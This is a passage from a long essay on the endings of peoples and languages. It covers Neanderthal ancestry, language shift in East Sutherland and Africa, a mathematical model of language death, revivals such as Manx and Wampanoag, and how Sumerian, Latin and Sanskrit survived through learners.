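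There was also violence. Cut and broken bones at Goyet, in Belgium, suggest that people ate some of the Neanderthals found there. Modern humans may not have been responsible, since dated bone tools suggest that the two populations did not overlap in Belgium. But nobody can cite the Neanderthals as a peaceful ending while the main explanations for their disappearance still include hunger, disease and displacement.

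### What survives of the Neanderthals

People from outside sub-Saharan Africa get 1–2% of their genome from Neanderthals, according to *Comparing Neanderthal introgression maps reveals core agreement but substantial heterogeneity*. Different people carry different pieces, so humanity as a whole has kept more of the Neanderthal genome than any one person carries. The similarity to the 2% in the dilution example is a coincidence, because the example follows a Neanderthal population as modern humans join it, while most of the Neanderthal DNA in living people entered modern human populations through interbreeding 40,000 to 50,000 years ago.

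Bossoms Mesa and colleagues found that the Neanderthal DNA in living people is slightly closer to that of a Neanderthal from Croatia than to that of one from Goyet, in Belgium. They conclude that most of the interbreeding probably took place outside north-western Europe. The Neanderthals of Belgium may have few living descendants or none. Nobody can trace any living language or custom to Neanderthals.

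### Whether living descendants change the judgement

Amadei and colleagues suggest that dilution would make the Neanderthals' end a disappearance "rather than a true extinction". Posth and colleagues describe the Roman takeover of Etruria as political rather than demographic. In both cases the survival of descendants makes the ending sound milder. To some extent it should, because descendants prove that some members lived to have children and that those children became part of the next population.

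Living descendants don't prove that a people ended peacefully, because conquerors have often had children with the women of peoples they defeated. Nor do they prove that anything the group cared about continued. An Etruscan priest would probably have taken little comfort from knowing that people in Tuscany would carry some of his genes but practise none of his rites, though a parent who cared mainly about having grandchildren might have been satisfied.

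Descendants are also in an odd position to complain about the mixing itself, since they would not exist if their ancestors had married only within the group, but they can complain about how people treat them now. Nobody today lives as an Etruscan or a Neanderthal, so nobody can be refused recognition as one. People in Kaifeng can still be refused recognition as Jews, and the clearest wrongs there are in how descendants are treated, not in the marriages that absorbed their ancestors.

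Ester Guo, one of those descendants, ran a private museum of Kaifeng's Jewish history in her family's old house from 2008. Police began interrupting her meetings with tourists and demanding their papers, and she abandoned the house in 2017. She was just as hurt to learn that Israel would require her to convert, which she took as a denial that she was Jewish. She read the whole Torah, found nothing in it about descent through the mother, and decided that Kaifeng's own Jewish culture was the one worth restoring.

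The house was in ruins when Haime met Guo in 2025. Guo told her, "it's better to let it die than to try to revive it", and said that people would then study how it had died.

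## When speakers choose another language: is anything lost?

The Etruscans and the Jews of Kaifeng lost a language along with much else, but many communities give up only their language. This can happen without anyone dying early or going childless, so language shift seems likely to provide an example of an ending that wronged nobody.

### Three generations in East Sutherland

In 1963 the American linguist Nancy Dorian began studying the Gaelic of Brora, Golspie and Embo, three fishing villages on the east coast of Sutherland in northern Scotland. Early in the nineteenth century, landowners had cleared the villagers' ancestors off inland farms to make room for sheep, and many had taken up fishing. The fisherfolk lived apart and married among themselves, and their neighbours looked down on them. By the 1960s they and their children, about two hundred people, were almost the only Gaelic speakers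 left on that coast.

In *Language Death* (1981), Dorian sorted these speakers by how well they knew the language, which largely matched their age. The oldest spoke Gaelic with ease. Their younger relatives were also fluent, but departed from the older grammar in small ways when she asked them to translate English sentences. A third group, whom she called semi-speakers, could make themselves understood in Gaelic but were far more comfortable in English. Many had learned it from a grandmother or another older relative they were close to. They followed Gaelic conversations easily and knew when to laugh. Their own children generally had no Gaelic.

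The parents who switched to English had good reasons. Fishing declined after the First World War, young people looked for work on shore, and speaking Gaelic marked people as fisherfolk. Dorian noticed that a language may hold steady for centuries and then suddenly "tip", so that parents stop passing it on within a generation or so.

*Say No More* (Hitt, 2004) describes the same sequence among the Kawesqar of southern Chile. The grandmother speaks the old language, her son understands it but grew up in Spanish, and the grandchildren speak only Spanish and giggle at her chatter. It also happens in families that were never evicted. The British journalist Sophia Smith Galer had an Italian grandmother in London who spoke a variety of Emilian, from northern Italy, with Smith Galer's mother. *Tongue-tied no more* (Davidson, 2026), a review of Smith Galer's book *How to Kill a Language*, reports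 that the language was passed down no further.

### How many languages are at risk

Michael Krauss, a linguist in Alaska, gave the best-known warning in *Endangered Languages* (1992), a set of essays by Hale, Krauss and colleagues in the journal *Language*. He called a language moribund if children no longer learn it as their mother tongue. By that test, 149 of the 187 native languages still spoken in the United States and Canada were moribund. He had to guess the share for the whole world. Bible translators had worked on about half of all languages or thought them healthy enough to work on. They had judged another 10% not healthy enough, and nobody knew enough about the remaining 40%. Estimates of the moribund share ran from 20% to 50% of some 6,000 languages, and Krauss favoured the higher figure.

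Krauss reached his most alarming number by counting the safe languages, which he took to be those with a state behind them or at least 100,000 speakers. There were about 600. On that basis he thought the coming century would bring "either the death or the doom" of 90% of languages, with doom meaning that children would have stopped learning them. Later writers dropped the distinction between death and doom. *Wikipedia*'s *Language death* cites a forecast that 90% would be extinct by 2050, which is a much stronger claim than any Krauss made.

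Ethnologue, the most widely cited catalogue, listed 7,168 living languages in 2023 and rated roughly 40% of them, or about 2,900, as endangered, according to Sallabank (2023), in *Linguistic Diversity*. Assessors judge endangerment by the number of speakers, the settings in which people use the language and, above all, whether children are learning it. The number of languages listed has grown from about 6,000 in 2000, mainly because cataloguers now include sign languages and have reclassified some dialects as languages. One recent edition added 22 languages and dropped 10, only four of which had become extinct.

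Smith Galer counts at least 244 language extinctions since 1950, about three a year, in a *Guardian* article excerpted in Language Log's *Losing languages*. Journalists often write that a language dies every two weeks, a line that SAPIENS's *Why Are Languages Worth Preserving?* quotes. That would be 26 a year. Records miss some extinctions, but they would have to miss seven out of eight for the journalists' figure to be right.

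The slow pace so far is not very reassuring, however, because a language still has speakers for seventy or eighty years after the last children learn it. Even by the lower estimate of 20%, children had already stopped learning about 1,200 languages by 1992. Unless somebody revives them, nearly all of these languages will have no speakers left by 2100.

### The quarrel in *Language*

Ken Hale, who organised the 1992 essays, had worked on eight languages that later became extinct. He accepted that languages have always disappeared, but thought the modern process was different. In earlier small societies, neighbouring languages had tended to merge, whereas now the languages of powerful states overwhelm local ones. Krauss asked whether anyone should mourn Eyak, an Alaskan language with two elderly speakers, any less than the panda. He wanted linguists to record threatened languages and campaign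 for them, as biologists do for species.

The phonetician Peter Ladefoged replied in the same journal with *Another view of endangered languages* (1992). He praised his colleagues' work but said that their views would be out of place in some African countries. Tanzania was trying to build a united nation, with Swahili as its common language, and saw tribalism as a threat. Ladefoged thought it irresponsible for a visiting linguist to do anything that seemed to encourage tribalism. According to *Language Death in Africa*, Tanzanian officials told researchers that a language map was not a priority, since so many languages were giving way to Swahili that it might be out of date within a few years.

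Ladefoged also described working in Kenya on Dahalo, a language with a few hundred speakers near the coast. The Endangered Languages Project's *Dahalo* has a word list that he and two colleagues recorded there in July 1991. Ladefoged asked one speaker whether his teenage sons spoke the language. The man smiled and said that they could still understand it but spoke only Swahili. He was proud that they had been to school and knew things he did not. Ladefoged asked who he was to say that the man was wrong.

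The father may have been typical. A survey quoted by the Endangered Languages Project found that every Dahalo the researchers met also spoke Swahili, and that people did not oppose written materials in Dahalo but took no personal interest in them.

In a 1993 reply, Dorian did not deny that the father was content, but thought Ladefoged had seen only one stage of a longer process. People who drop a despised language to get ahead are often glad to be rid of it. Regret tends to come later, among descendants who are secure enough not to fear contempt, and some of them blame their elders for not passing the language on. She also doubted that a linguist could stay out of politics by recording a language and going home.

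Dorian is right that the father could not speak for his grandchildren. But their regret would not show that he chose badly, since they might owe their security partly to his choice. Their best complaint would be that he could have taught his sons both languages. The boys would have learned Swahili at school and from their neighbours anyway, so speaking Dahalo at home might have done them little harm.

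### The case against mourning

Salikoko Mufwene, a linguist at the University of Chicago, makes the fullest case that people give up languages for good reasons. In *Colonisation, Globalisation, and the Future of Languages in the Twenty-first Century* (2002), he complains that linguists lament the languages that have disappeared but never ask what the speakers gained. He argues that, genocide aside, most languages have disappeared through slow assimilation in peacetime, while wars have often made people cling to their own. Speakers of many African languages have recently switched to other African languages that offered them a surer living, not to English or French.

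In a later chapter for Filipović and Pütz's *Endangered Languages and Languages in Danger* (2016), Mufwene compares a language to a metal tool that rusts when nobody uses it. People rarely plan to abandon their language. They mean to stay bilingual but find fewer and fewer occasions to speak it. A culture doesn't always end with its language. Brazilians, for example, speak Portuguese but have a culture quite unlike Portugal's. Mufwene also points out that languages have always replaced one another. Latin displaced an unknown number of Celtic languages and then developed into French, Spanish and the other Romance languages, so someone who wants to return to an ancestral language has to decide how many generations to go back.

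Mufwene's strongest argument is that children taught in a heritage language may struggle to find work if the jobs in their country require another. He thinks linguists should be ashamed if they want diversity for the good of their profession and ignore this risk. He doesn't want to abandon every threatened language, but he insists that saving one means creating a society in which people have reasons to speak it.

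The British writer Kenan Malik goes further in *Let them die* (Prospect, 2000). His best point is that a person has the right to speak any language she likes, but nobody has a duty to listen, reply or pay for its upkeep, and the language itself has no right to exist. Turkey wronged Kurds when it banned Kurdish, but in Malik's view nobody wronged Marie Smith Jones, by then the last speaker of Eyak, merely because no one else wanted to speak it. He believes most languages die out because their speakers want a better life, and that outsiders who praise traditional ways are asking other people to stay poor. In *Romancing the tongue* (2011), he adds that the idea of each language as a unique window on the world comes from the same Romantic philosophy that later contributed to theories of race.

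Malik is right that a language cannot be a victim, though its speakers can. An idea can also be true even if it is related to objectionable ones. His claim that a language with a few hundred speakers "is not a language at all" is wrong, because several hundred people can court, quarrel and trade in it every day. Eyak is also a poor example of free choice. When Smith Jones died in 2008, her daughter said the children had not learned Eyak because they grew up when people thought it wrong to speak anything but English.

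### How free is the choice?

Some language shifts are plainly forced. Davis (2026) begins *Endangered Languages and the Efforts to Preserve Them* with states that banned a language and punished people for using it, as happened with Irish, Welsh and many Native American languages. *Language as Refuge* (2025), a letter to the editors of World Literature Today, objects to essays on language death that leave out this deliberate destruction.

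In other cases, the force came before the choice of language. Tens of thousands of people spoke Ubykh on the Black Sea coast until Russia conquered the region in the nineteenth century and drove them into the Ottoman Empire. The last fluent speaker died in Turkey in 1992. Ubykh parents who raised their children in Turkish may have chosen freely among the options they had, but the expulsion had scattered the people their children could have spoken Ubykh with.

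A choice can also rest on a mistake. When the Hualapai of Arizona started a bilingual school programme in the 1970s, many people, including teachers, believed that the Hualapai language could not express abstract ideas. Elsewhere, teachers and doctors have told parents that two languages would confuse a child. Someone who gives up a language on such advice has been misled, even if nobody threatened them.

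Sometimes parents keep up their language and their children shift to another anyway, without meaning to decide the language's future. In 1982 the Hualapai programme's staff visited the homes of 157 pupils. They found that 92% of the children came from homes where Hualapai was the main language, yet the children mostly spoke English, even with their families.

One useful test is whether parents would still have switched if nobody had punished, despised or deceived speakers of the old language. Many in East Sutherland might not have. The Dahalo father probably would have, because Swahili would still have been the language of school and work. Smith Galer's family probably would have too, since a mountain variety of Emilian is of little use in London. Her family's shift looks as blameless as any in this history, but it ended the language's use only in her family, and other people still speak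 it in the Apennines.

### A model of the tipping point

Free choices can add up to a result that the people choosing did not want. The mathematicians Daniel Abrams and Steven Strogatz published a simple model of this in 2003, in *Modelling the dynamics of language death*. They tested it on declines including that of Gaelic in Sutherland, the county where Dorian worked.

The model divides a population of constant size into speakers of language X and speakers of language Y. *Microscopic and Macroscopic Simulation of Competition between Languages* writes it in one line:

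dx/dt = (1 − x)·xᵃ·s − x·(1 − x)ᵃ·(1 − s)

Here *x* is the share of people who speak X, and *s* is the status of X, a number between 0 and 1 that stands for its usefulness and prestige. The status of Y is 1 − *s*. The first term is the flow of people into X, which is the share who could switch, 1 − *x*, times the pull of X on each of them. The second term is the flow out of X. The exponent *a* sets how much the number of speakers matters. If *a* is 1, the language with higher status always replaces the other. If *a* is above 1, having more speakers is a further advantage, so a language with lower status can replace one with higher status if it starts with enough speakers. *Modeling the life and death of competing languages* (Seoane and Mira, 2017) reports that data on 42 declining languages gave an exponent of about 1.31.

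The two flows balance when

x ÷ (1 − x) = [(1 − s) ÷ s]^(1 ÷ (a − 1))

Suppose X has a status of 0.4, slightly below Y's 0.6. The right-hand side is 1.5 to the power 3.23, or about 3.7, so the flows balance when 3.7 ÷ 4.7, or 79%, of people speak X. This balance is unstable. If 70% of people speak X, the flow out of it (0.087) exceeds the flow in (0.075), and X shrinks until nobody speaks it. If 85% speak it, the flow in (0.048) exceeds the flow out (0.042), and Y disappears instead.

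So a language that three-quarters of the population speak can die out because its rival is a little more useful. Raising its status, *s*, from 0.4 to 0.45 can save it, because the share of speakers it needs to survive falls from 79% to 66%. A minority language needs a much higher status. In simulations reported in *Birth, survival and death of languages by Monte Carlo simulation* (2007), a language that started with 10% of the population won only if its status was 0.7 or higher. The exact threshold from the formula is about 0.66.

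In a hypothetical town, 75% of families speak X and nearly all of them hope their grandchildren will too. Each couple can see that another language, Y, offers slightly better prospects and that one family's choice won't determine whether X survives. When a few couples switch, X becomes a little less useful to everyone else, so the next couples have less reason to keep it. The town eventually loses X even though most of its people would have voted to keep it and nobody acted foolishly or under threat.

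However, the equation leaves out what people want, so it would give the same curve if the whole town were glad to lose X. It shows that an unwanted ending can result from free choices, but only fieldwork like Dorian's can show whether that has happened in a particular community.

### What the model leaves out

The largest omission is bilingual people. Dorian's Gaelic speakers all also spoke English, and a model with only two groups cannot represent them or semi-speakers. The physicists Jorge Mira and Ángel Paredes added a bilingual group in *Interlinguistic similarity and language death dynamics* and fitted the result to Galician and Spanish in north-west Spain. Their extra parameter measures how readily people who learn the second language keep the first, which is easier when the two are similar. In their model, both languages can survive alongside a bilingual group.

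Bilingualism does not guarantee that both languages survive. *Capturing the diversity of multilingual societies* (2021) describes another bilingual model in which both last only if the exponent is below 1, well under the fitted value. When Tamm, Heinsalu and colleagues included memory and the effort of learning in *Learning thresholds lead to stable language coexistence* (2024), they found that two languages could persist side by side. Geography can also help a minority. In one simulation that Seoane and Mira describe, a lower-status language survived and eventually won when its speakers lived close together, but lost when they were spread out.

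The exponent of 1.31 also comes from languages that were already declining, so we can infer little from it about how often small languages keep their speakers. And the model treats status as fixed, although governments can change it. Quebec moved its whole economy into French, and Mufwene credits this with keeping the language strong there. In an email about a newspaper's account of the work, Abrams (2003) said that he and Strogatz had never claimed to predict the year a language would die.

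### Who loses what

The most immediate losses fall on the last fluent speakers, who have fewer and fewer people to talk to and whose grandchildren can't follow what they say. But the family may gain schooling, work and a wider choice of friends. A child brought up only in Swahili has not lost anything she once had, though she may later wish she could have talked to her grandfather in Dahalo.

When a language disappears, linguists lose evidence of what human languages can be like. Ubykh had 84 consonants and only two vowels, which few would have guessed was possible. The linguist Ken Hale gave the example of Damin, a special language that men on Mornington Island in northern Australia learned at initiation. It had a couple of hundred words at most, but the men could express almost anything with it because each word covered a family of ideas. Missionaries stopped the initiations, and Hale remarked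 that most of the people who destroyed Damin never knew it existed.

As Davis argues, scientific interest is a reason to record a language carefully, but much less of a reason to keep a community speaking it. However, later linguists will think of questions that they can't answer from recordings but could answer by asking a living speaker.

The other kind of knowledge concerns the world. The Hanunóo, farmers in the Philippines, have forty expressions for types of soil. Drug researchers studying folk remedies made from the rosy periwinkle found a substance that doctors now use to treat Hodgkin's disease. But people can often express what they know about plants in a new language, and they may forget this knowledge because they have left the land, whichever language they speak. The philosopher Nikhil Krishnan, whom Davis quotes, adds that languages also preserve errors and prejudices, such as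 calling whales fish or marking caste in forms of address.

There is less evidence that each language gives its speakers a distinct view of the world. Russian has separate basic words for light and dark blue, and one experiment found that this had a real but very small effect. Russian speakers matched shades of blue 124 milliseconds faster when the wrong answer fell on the other side of the boundary between light and dark blue, while English speakers showed no such difference.

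The loss to the world is harder to weigh. Losing one more language hardly changes the world's variety, but losing half of them would. Mufwene asks that new languages be counted as well as lost ones. These include the creoles and new varieties of English that Sallabank describes, but she notes that they are replacing languages that differed more from one another. Davis wonders whether people who mourn dying languages should also mourn the English of Chaucer's time, but that English gradually became one that people still speak, whereas Ubykh has no later form. Writing can keep a language in use after its native speakers are gone, as it did with Sumerian, Latin and Sanskrit, but many threatened languages have little written down.

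### Language and well-being

Some campaigners argue that losing a language damages people's health. The study they cite most is *Aboriginal Language Knowledge and Youth Suicide* (2007), in which Darcy Hallett, Michael Chandler and Christopher Lalonde compared about 150 First Nations communities in British Columbia. In the 16 where at least half the people said they could hold a conversation in their own language, the youth suicide rate was about 13 per 100,000 a year. In the others it was about 97. Language knowledge still predicted suicide rates after the researchers allowed for six other signs of cultural continuity, such as self-government and pursuing land claims.

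The gap is striking, but the 16 small communities have so few young people that one or two more deaths would have changed their rate a great deal. The study also compared communities, not individuals, so it does not show that the young people who spoke the language were the ones protected. The most serious problem is that whatever destroyed a language may also have done the other damage. Canada's residential schools took children from their parents and punished them for speaking their own languages. A community that lost fewer children to those schools would probably have more speakers and less grief today, even if speaking the language did nothing for anyone's health.

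Later research has similar findings and similar weaknesses. Richard Oster and colleagues (2014) studied 31 First Nations in Alberta, where diabetes rates ranged from 1.2% to 18.3%. Communities with more speakers of their own language had less diabetes, even after the researchers adjusted for social and economic differences. A 2022 review led by the linguist Douglas Whalen found that most studies, but not all, linked Indigenous languages to better health. Davis adds that people who are already doing well may be keener to study their heritage language.

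The evidence is good enough to take the possible benefit seriously, particularly where a state both broke up families and suppressed their language. It does not show that the Dahalo boys, or a girl in London whose family has stopped speaking Emilian, will be less healthy as a result.

### Bringing a language back

Krauss noted that languages differ greatly from species because people can sometimes revive a language after its last native speaker has died. Manx, the Gaelic language of the Isle of Man, lost its last native speaker, Ned Maddrell, in 1974. By then enthusiasts had learned it from him and other old people and had made recordings. A primary school that teaches in Manx opened in 2001. When UNESCO listed the language as extinct in 2009, pupils wrote to ask what language they were writing in, and UNESCO changed the entry. In the 2021 census, about 2,200 islanders, fewer than 3% of the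 population, said they knew some Manx.

Wampanoag, a language of south-eastern Massachusetts, had not been spoken for more than a century when Jessie Little Doe Baird began to revive it in 1993. She studied linguistics under Hale at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Her sources included a Bible printed in 1663 and letters and land deeds that Wampanoag people had written in their own language, and she used related languages to help work out the pronunciation. She raised her youngest daughter in Wampanoag from birth, and the daughter became its first native speaker in generations.

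Such successes take unusual determination. The linguist John McWhorter, in an article for the Manhattan Institute, recalls spending some weeks teaching a group of Native Americans their ancestral language. He thought the lessons were worthwhile if they made the students feel closer to their ancestors, but he believed that busy adults would never learn more than some words and expressions. Schools alone may not be enough either. Mufwene points out that Ireland has taught Irish to its children for about a century but produced few people who use it daily. In Ecuador, according to the New Statesman (2026), one social worker starts well before school by encouraging expectant parents to speak Kichwa to babies in the womb.

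Revival brings back a working language, and sometimes children grow up speaking it. It cannot recover the jokes, stories and turns of phrase that nobody recorded. Revivers also have to invent words and choose one standard where there were several dialects, so the new language is partly their own creation. Most Manx speakers today also grew up with English and speak Manx because they want to, which was seldom true of Maddrell's neighbours.

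How much of a language a later generation can recover depends on what earlier generations left behind. Baird had a whole Bible and a large body of everyday writing to work from. If the Dahalo father's grandchildren ever want to learn his language, they can listen to the word lists from July 1991, which the Endangered Languages Project has put online.

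## Sumerian, Latin and Sanskrit after their native speakers

Manx and Wampanoag each lost their last native speaker, and later learners brought them back into use. Sumerian, Latin and Sanskrit have depended on learners for far longer. People went on praying, arguing and writing poetry in them for many centuries, though almost everyone who used them had learned them from a teacher.

### When people stopped speaking Sumerian

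In the third millennium BC, people in the far south of Iraq spoke Sumerian, which has no known relatives. Their northern neighbours spoke Akkadian, a Semitic language related to Hebrew and Arabic. Akkadian eventually replaced Sumerian in the south too, but nobody recorded when. Christopher Woods and Piotr Michalowski disagree about the timing in *Margins of Writing, Origins of Cultures* (Sanders, 2006). Woods thinks people still used Sumerian in daily life under the Third Dynasty of Ur, from about 2100 to 2000 BC, and in some places for centuries afterwards. Michalowski thinks the decisive shift probably began earlier, under the kings of Akkad who conquered the south, and that spoken Sumerian was close to its end under the kings of Ur.

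Woods and Michalowski disagree about whether administrative records show that people still spoke Sumerian under the kings of Ur. Scribes of the period left tens of thousands of these records, most of them in Sumerian. Woods asks why clerks would keep routine accounts in a language that nobody spoke. Michalowski answers that a government's choice of written language is political and tells us little about what people spoke. Medieval clerks, for example, kept accounts in Latin. Woods replies that many of those clerks spoke languages descended from Latin, whereas Akkadian is unrelated to Sumerian. But English clerks also kept accounts in Latin, and English isn't descended from it, so the records alone can't settle the matter.

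Personal names are better evidence. At Girsu, a southern city, about 94% of recorded names in this period were Sumerian. Names can stay in use after a language dies, but Sumerian names were often whole sentences, and parents were still inventing new ones. Labourers had names meaning "Father has added another one to the family" and "She said, 'He is beautiful!'" Woods also points to private sale records from the city of Nippur, written by people with only some training who seem to have spelled words as they heard them. In one Sumerian letter, a wife demands to know why her husband is damaging her reputation because of the children. If neither of them spoke Sumerian, someone had to translate her words into it and then back for him.

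Michalowski's evidence comes mostly from the court, and two of the clues are weak. A princess from Mari, in Syria, married into the royal family of Ur and took an Akkadian name meaning "she loves Ur", but Woods suggests she may have chosen a name in the language she grew up with. In one hymn King Shulgi boasts of knowing five languages, including Sumerian but not Akkadian. The scholar Gonzalo Rubio infers that Sumerian was not his mother tongue, since people don't usually boast of knowing their own. But in another hymn Shulgi says he knows Amorite as well as he knows Sumerian, which a native speaker of Sumerian might say.

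Woods has the better case about the countryside around Girsu. The evidence for the following centuries is thinner. At Nippur the share of Sumerian names fell from 63% in the twentieth century BC to 53% in the nineteenth and 19% in the eighteenth. That looks like a language going out of use, but some of these names may be poor evidence of what people spoke, since most Sumerian names in the northern city of Sippar were another way of writing Akkadian ones.

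Woods's account of how Sumerian stopped being spoken resembles what Dorian saw in East Sutherland. Southerners became bilingual, while northerners rarely learned Sumerian, so Akkadian was the more useful language to pass on. Harvests also failed around the time the dynasty of Ur fell, and families from the Sumerian-speaking districts probably moved to places where they needed Akkadian. Nobody knows how many parents gave up Sumerian willingly.

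### School Sumerian

Scribes went on learning Sumerian for roughly two thousand years. In the early second millennium BC, boys learned it in small, probably private schools called *edubba* ("tablet house"). They copied lists of words, then proverbs, then literature.

Much of the teaching was oral, and school dialogues mock the boy whose tongue is too heavy for Sumerian. In one surviving exercise, a teacher makes a pupil translate everyday classroom orders, such as "take the clay, knead it, flatten it", from Akkadian into Sumerian and back. Other tablets drill phrases such as "from here", "from there" and "from yonder", or commands to a brewer to crush, dry and winnow the malt. Written stories rarely need so many words for pointing at things, so Woods concludes that the schools were teaching conversation. He thinks they did so because everyday Sumerian was declining.

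By the seventeenth century BC people wrote their letters and accounts in Akkadian, and many of the boys who learned Sumerian at school may never have used it again after graduating. Yet most of the Sumerian literature known today comes from their exercise tablets.

The teachers and scribes also altered what they passed on. According to Michalowski, the first kings of Ur had already thrown out most of the older literature, which was mainly about gods, and commissioned works praising themselves. Later scribes rewrote nearly everything to suit the spelling and grammar of their own day. The earliest word lists contain many words that nobody can now translate, partly because later scribes no longer used them and so never explained them.

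After the middle of the second millennium BC, the schools taught far fewer works and gave each an Akkadian translation. Some of the best copies come from Assyria, north of the old Sumerian cities. *Sumerian in the Middle Assyrian Period* notes that tablets there preserve learning that often survives poorly where it originated.

Scribes sometimes kept the form of a text after it had lost its practical use. The brewing drills had probably helped scribes talk to workers who spoke Sumerian. A later exercise copies their format, but its commands are to take up bows and prepare a chariot for battle. Woods thinks this exercise had no purpose outside the classroom.

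Priests chanted in Sumerian and healers recited it over their patients. In the first millennium BC Aramaic replaced Akkadian as the everyday language, so the scribes were maintaining two languages that nobody spoke at home. The scribes continued into the first centuries AD. After that nobody could read Sumerian until the nineteenth century, when scholars deciphered it largely because Babylonian and Assyrian scribes had left translations and word lists.

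### Latin without a last speaker

Latin had no last native speaker, and no generation decided to stop speaking it. Children in Spain, Gaul and Italy understood their parents, but small changes accumulated until people in different regions were speaking early forms of Spanish, French and Italian. For example, Cicero would have said *cantabo* for "I will sing", but ordinary speakers came to prefer *cantare habeo*, literally "I have to sing". Over the centuries, the two words merged into one, becoming *chanterai* in French and *cantaré* in Spanish.

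Schools, meanwhile, taught people to write as the classical authors had written. For a long time speech and writing may have seemed like a single language with old-fashioned spelling. The historian Roger Wright, whose work Michalowski draws on, argues that early medieval readers treated written Latin much as English readers treat "knight", in which they pronounce neither the *k* nor the *gh*. Around 800 Charlemagne's adviser Alcuin introduced a new pronunciation that followed the spelling. On Wright's account, this led people to think of Latin and the Romance languages as separate languages. In 813 a church council at Tours told bishops to have sermons put into the "rustic Roman" tongue, or into German, so that everyone could follow them.

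Lawyers, priests and university teachers across Europe went on using the Latin they learned at school, even in countries where nobody had ever spoken it at home. Isaac Newton published his *Principia* in Latin in 1687, Hungary's parliament used the language into the nineteenth century, and the Catholic Church still issues laws in it. Its users added words for things the Romans had never seen but kept the old grammar, so a student in 1700 could read both Cicero and Newton.

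### Descendants and custodians

People have carried on Latin in two ways. Each generation learned the language from the one before, and it changed into *descendants* such as Italian. *Custodians* learn the old form on purpose, preserve it and use it. They need not be related to its first speakers, so AI systems could in principle fill the role.

Whether Latin survives in the Latin of the schools or in the Romance languages depends on the test. School Latin is closer to the original, since a Roman could have read a medieval charter more easily than a modern Italian newspaper. But the Romance languages are clearly the better answer if the test is an unbroken chain in which each step was acceptable to the people who took it. These tests are close to the ones Mogensen describes for the survival of humanity.

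It seems fairest to say that Latin survived both as Italian and as a language taught in schools, and that each kept something a Roman might have cared about that the other lost. A Roman mother who wanted her descendants to sing to their babies in words that came from her own could be content with Italian, but a poet who wanted readers needed the schools, since an Italian who has never studied Latin cannot get through a page of Virgil.

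Other languages had only descendants, only custodians, or neither. Sumerian has no descendant, so when the last scribes stopped teaching it, only buried tablets remained. Etruscan has no descendant either, and nobody preserved its literature. A language with descendants but no custodians can be forgotten even though each generation learns its speech from the one before, as happened to the unwritten ancestors of many modern languages.

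Like the Shakers, the custodians of a language without native speakers must recruit all their successors from outside, from families who speak something else. *The death of Sumerian as a spoken language*, a page from the Cuneiform Digital Library Initiative, notes that a change in the school curriculum can badly damage a prestigious language that people learn mainly through formal teaching.

### Did Sanskrit die?

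For most of its history, people learned Sanskrit through study. Hindi, Bengali and Marathi descend from spoken dialects closely related to it, but the poets and philosophers who wrote in Sanskrit over the past two thousand years generally grew up speaking other languages. Even so, courts and scholars used it from what is now Pakistan to Java.

The loss of native speakers therefore can't explain any later decline. Pollock (2001), in *The Death of Sanskrit*, calls the usual division between living and dead languages naive, because everyone has to learn a written language and writers can keep changing one that nobody speaks at home. He looks instead at whether authors were still producing new literature that people elsewhere wanted to read, judging by whether others copied, commented on, anthologized or taught it. He argues that by this standard Sanskrit literature died at different times in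 different places.

Pollock's first case is Kashmir. One evening in about 1140, a court official in what is now Srinagar invited more than thirty people to hear his brother Mankha read a new epic about the god Shiva. The guests included philosophers, physicians, ambassadors and Kalhana, who was writing a famous history of Kashmir's kings in verse. Within fifty years, Pollock writes, Kashmir had stopped producing courtly epics and plays, and poets wrote little but hymns. When a fifteenth-century sultan brought peace and supported Sanskrit, his court scholar Jonaraja continued Kalhana's history and compared his own work to ditch water flowing into a river. People still copied manuscripts and wrote commentaries, but in Pollock's view they had lost the ability to make new literature.

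Pollock blames the decline of Sanskrit literature in Kashmir on the collapse of political order there. A run of violent and incompetent kings had destroyed the court life that supported poets. Muslim conquest cannot be the cause, since Turkic rule in Kashmir began only around 1320, after the decline had begun.

Sanskrit had plenty of royal support in Vijayanagara, an empire that ruled much of southern India from about 1340 to 1565. Scholars wrote many treatises, but the poems and plays mostly celebrated the king's victories, and few people elsewhere read them. A version of the Indian epic the *Mahabharata* in Kannada, the regional language, survives in more than 150 manuscripts, while a Sanskrit version written at court lay uncopied in the palace library.

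The third case is the closest Pollock comes to an exception. Jagannatha, who died around 1670, spent part of his career at the Mughal court in Delhi. He wrote a poem reproaching his dead son for running away to the other world, and a series of poems mourning his wife. According to Pollock, no Sanskrit poet had written about such losses in this way before. Jagannatha may not have meant all these poems as autobiography. In his book on poetics, he suggests that the speaker of one of the poems to his wife could be a student in love with his teacher's daughter. He had no successor of the same stature.

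Pollock's last example is Bengal under the British, where a survey of five districts in the 1830s found 353 Sanskrit schools with 2,555 students. Most studied grammar, logic or law. Those who studied literature read works from the fourth to the twelfth centuries, with one recent exception. Ishwarachandra Vidyasagar, who taught at the Sanskrit college in Calcutta, wrote his satirical and anti-colonial pamphlets in Bengali.

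Pollock describes the two centuries before 1750 as among the most inventive in Sanskrit logic, grammar and law. Scholarship could thrive while poetry declined, which suggests that custodians find it easier to maintain a language for specialists than to foster new imaginative work in it.

### Hanneder's reply

In *On "The Death of Sanskrit"*, Hanneder (2002) accepts that there were sharp breaks but describes them as change. He mainly objects that Western scholars have concentrated on early Sanskrit and left later works unedited, uncollected and unread, so an apparent gap in the record may only reflect a lack of research. One preservation project in Nepal has recorded 160,000 documents, most of them in Sanskrit. For Kashmir, he cites Sahib Kaul, a seventeenth-century author whose long poem about the names of the goddess is a full courtly work in which he also argues for his own religious group.

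Hanneder also accuses Pollock of changing the test to suit the case. He says Pollock counts works when authors wrote little, but when they wrote a lot, Pollock calls the works poor or says they never circulated outside the palace. Hanneder doubts that modern critics can judge quality across 1,500 years of poetry. He also thinks Pollock is wrong to treat personal feeling as a sign that Sanskrit was alive, because classical Sanskrit poets seldom wrote about themselves.

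His examples from the nineteenth century include a novel-like prose work of 1870 about the Maratha king Shivaji, and a debate over Indian and Western models of the cosmos in which scholars published replies to one another within two years. He also praises a long epic by a Nepalese scholar, Sukritidatta Panta, who died in 1873. Its style is hard to distinguish from that of works nearly a thousand years older, and Western specialists knew nothing of it until recently.

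Panta's epic supports both sides. It shows that a poet in the nineteenth century could still write full-length Sanskrit poetry to a high standard. But it could also pass for a tenth-century work, which is what Pollock would expect from a literature that had stopped responding to the world around it. Hanneder has shown that nobody knows enough to say that good new writing ceased, but not that such writing still reached readers across India, as Kashmir's literary theory had before 1200. On that narrower point, Pollock's argument holds up fairly well.

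Madhav Deshpande took the same side as Hanneder in an August 2001 message to an email list for scholars of India. *Death of Sanskrit* compares the language to a cat with nine lives and mentions a Marathi writer of the 1920s who described a revival of Sanskrit studies in the late nineteenth century, under the British education system. A revival of study is encouraging for a language's custodians, but Pollock's claim was about new literature.

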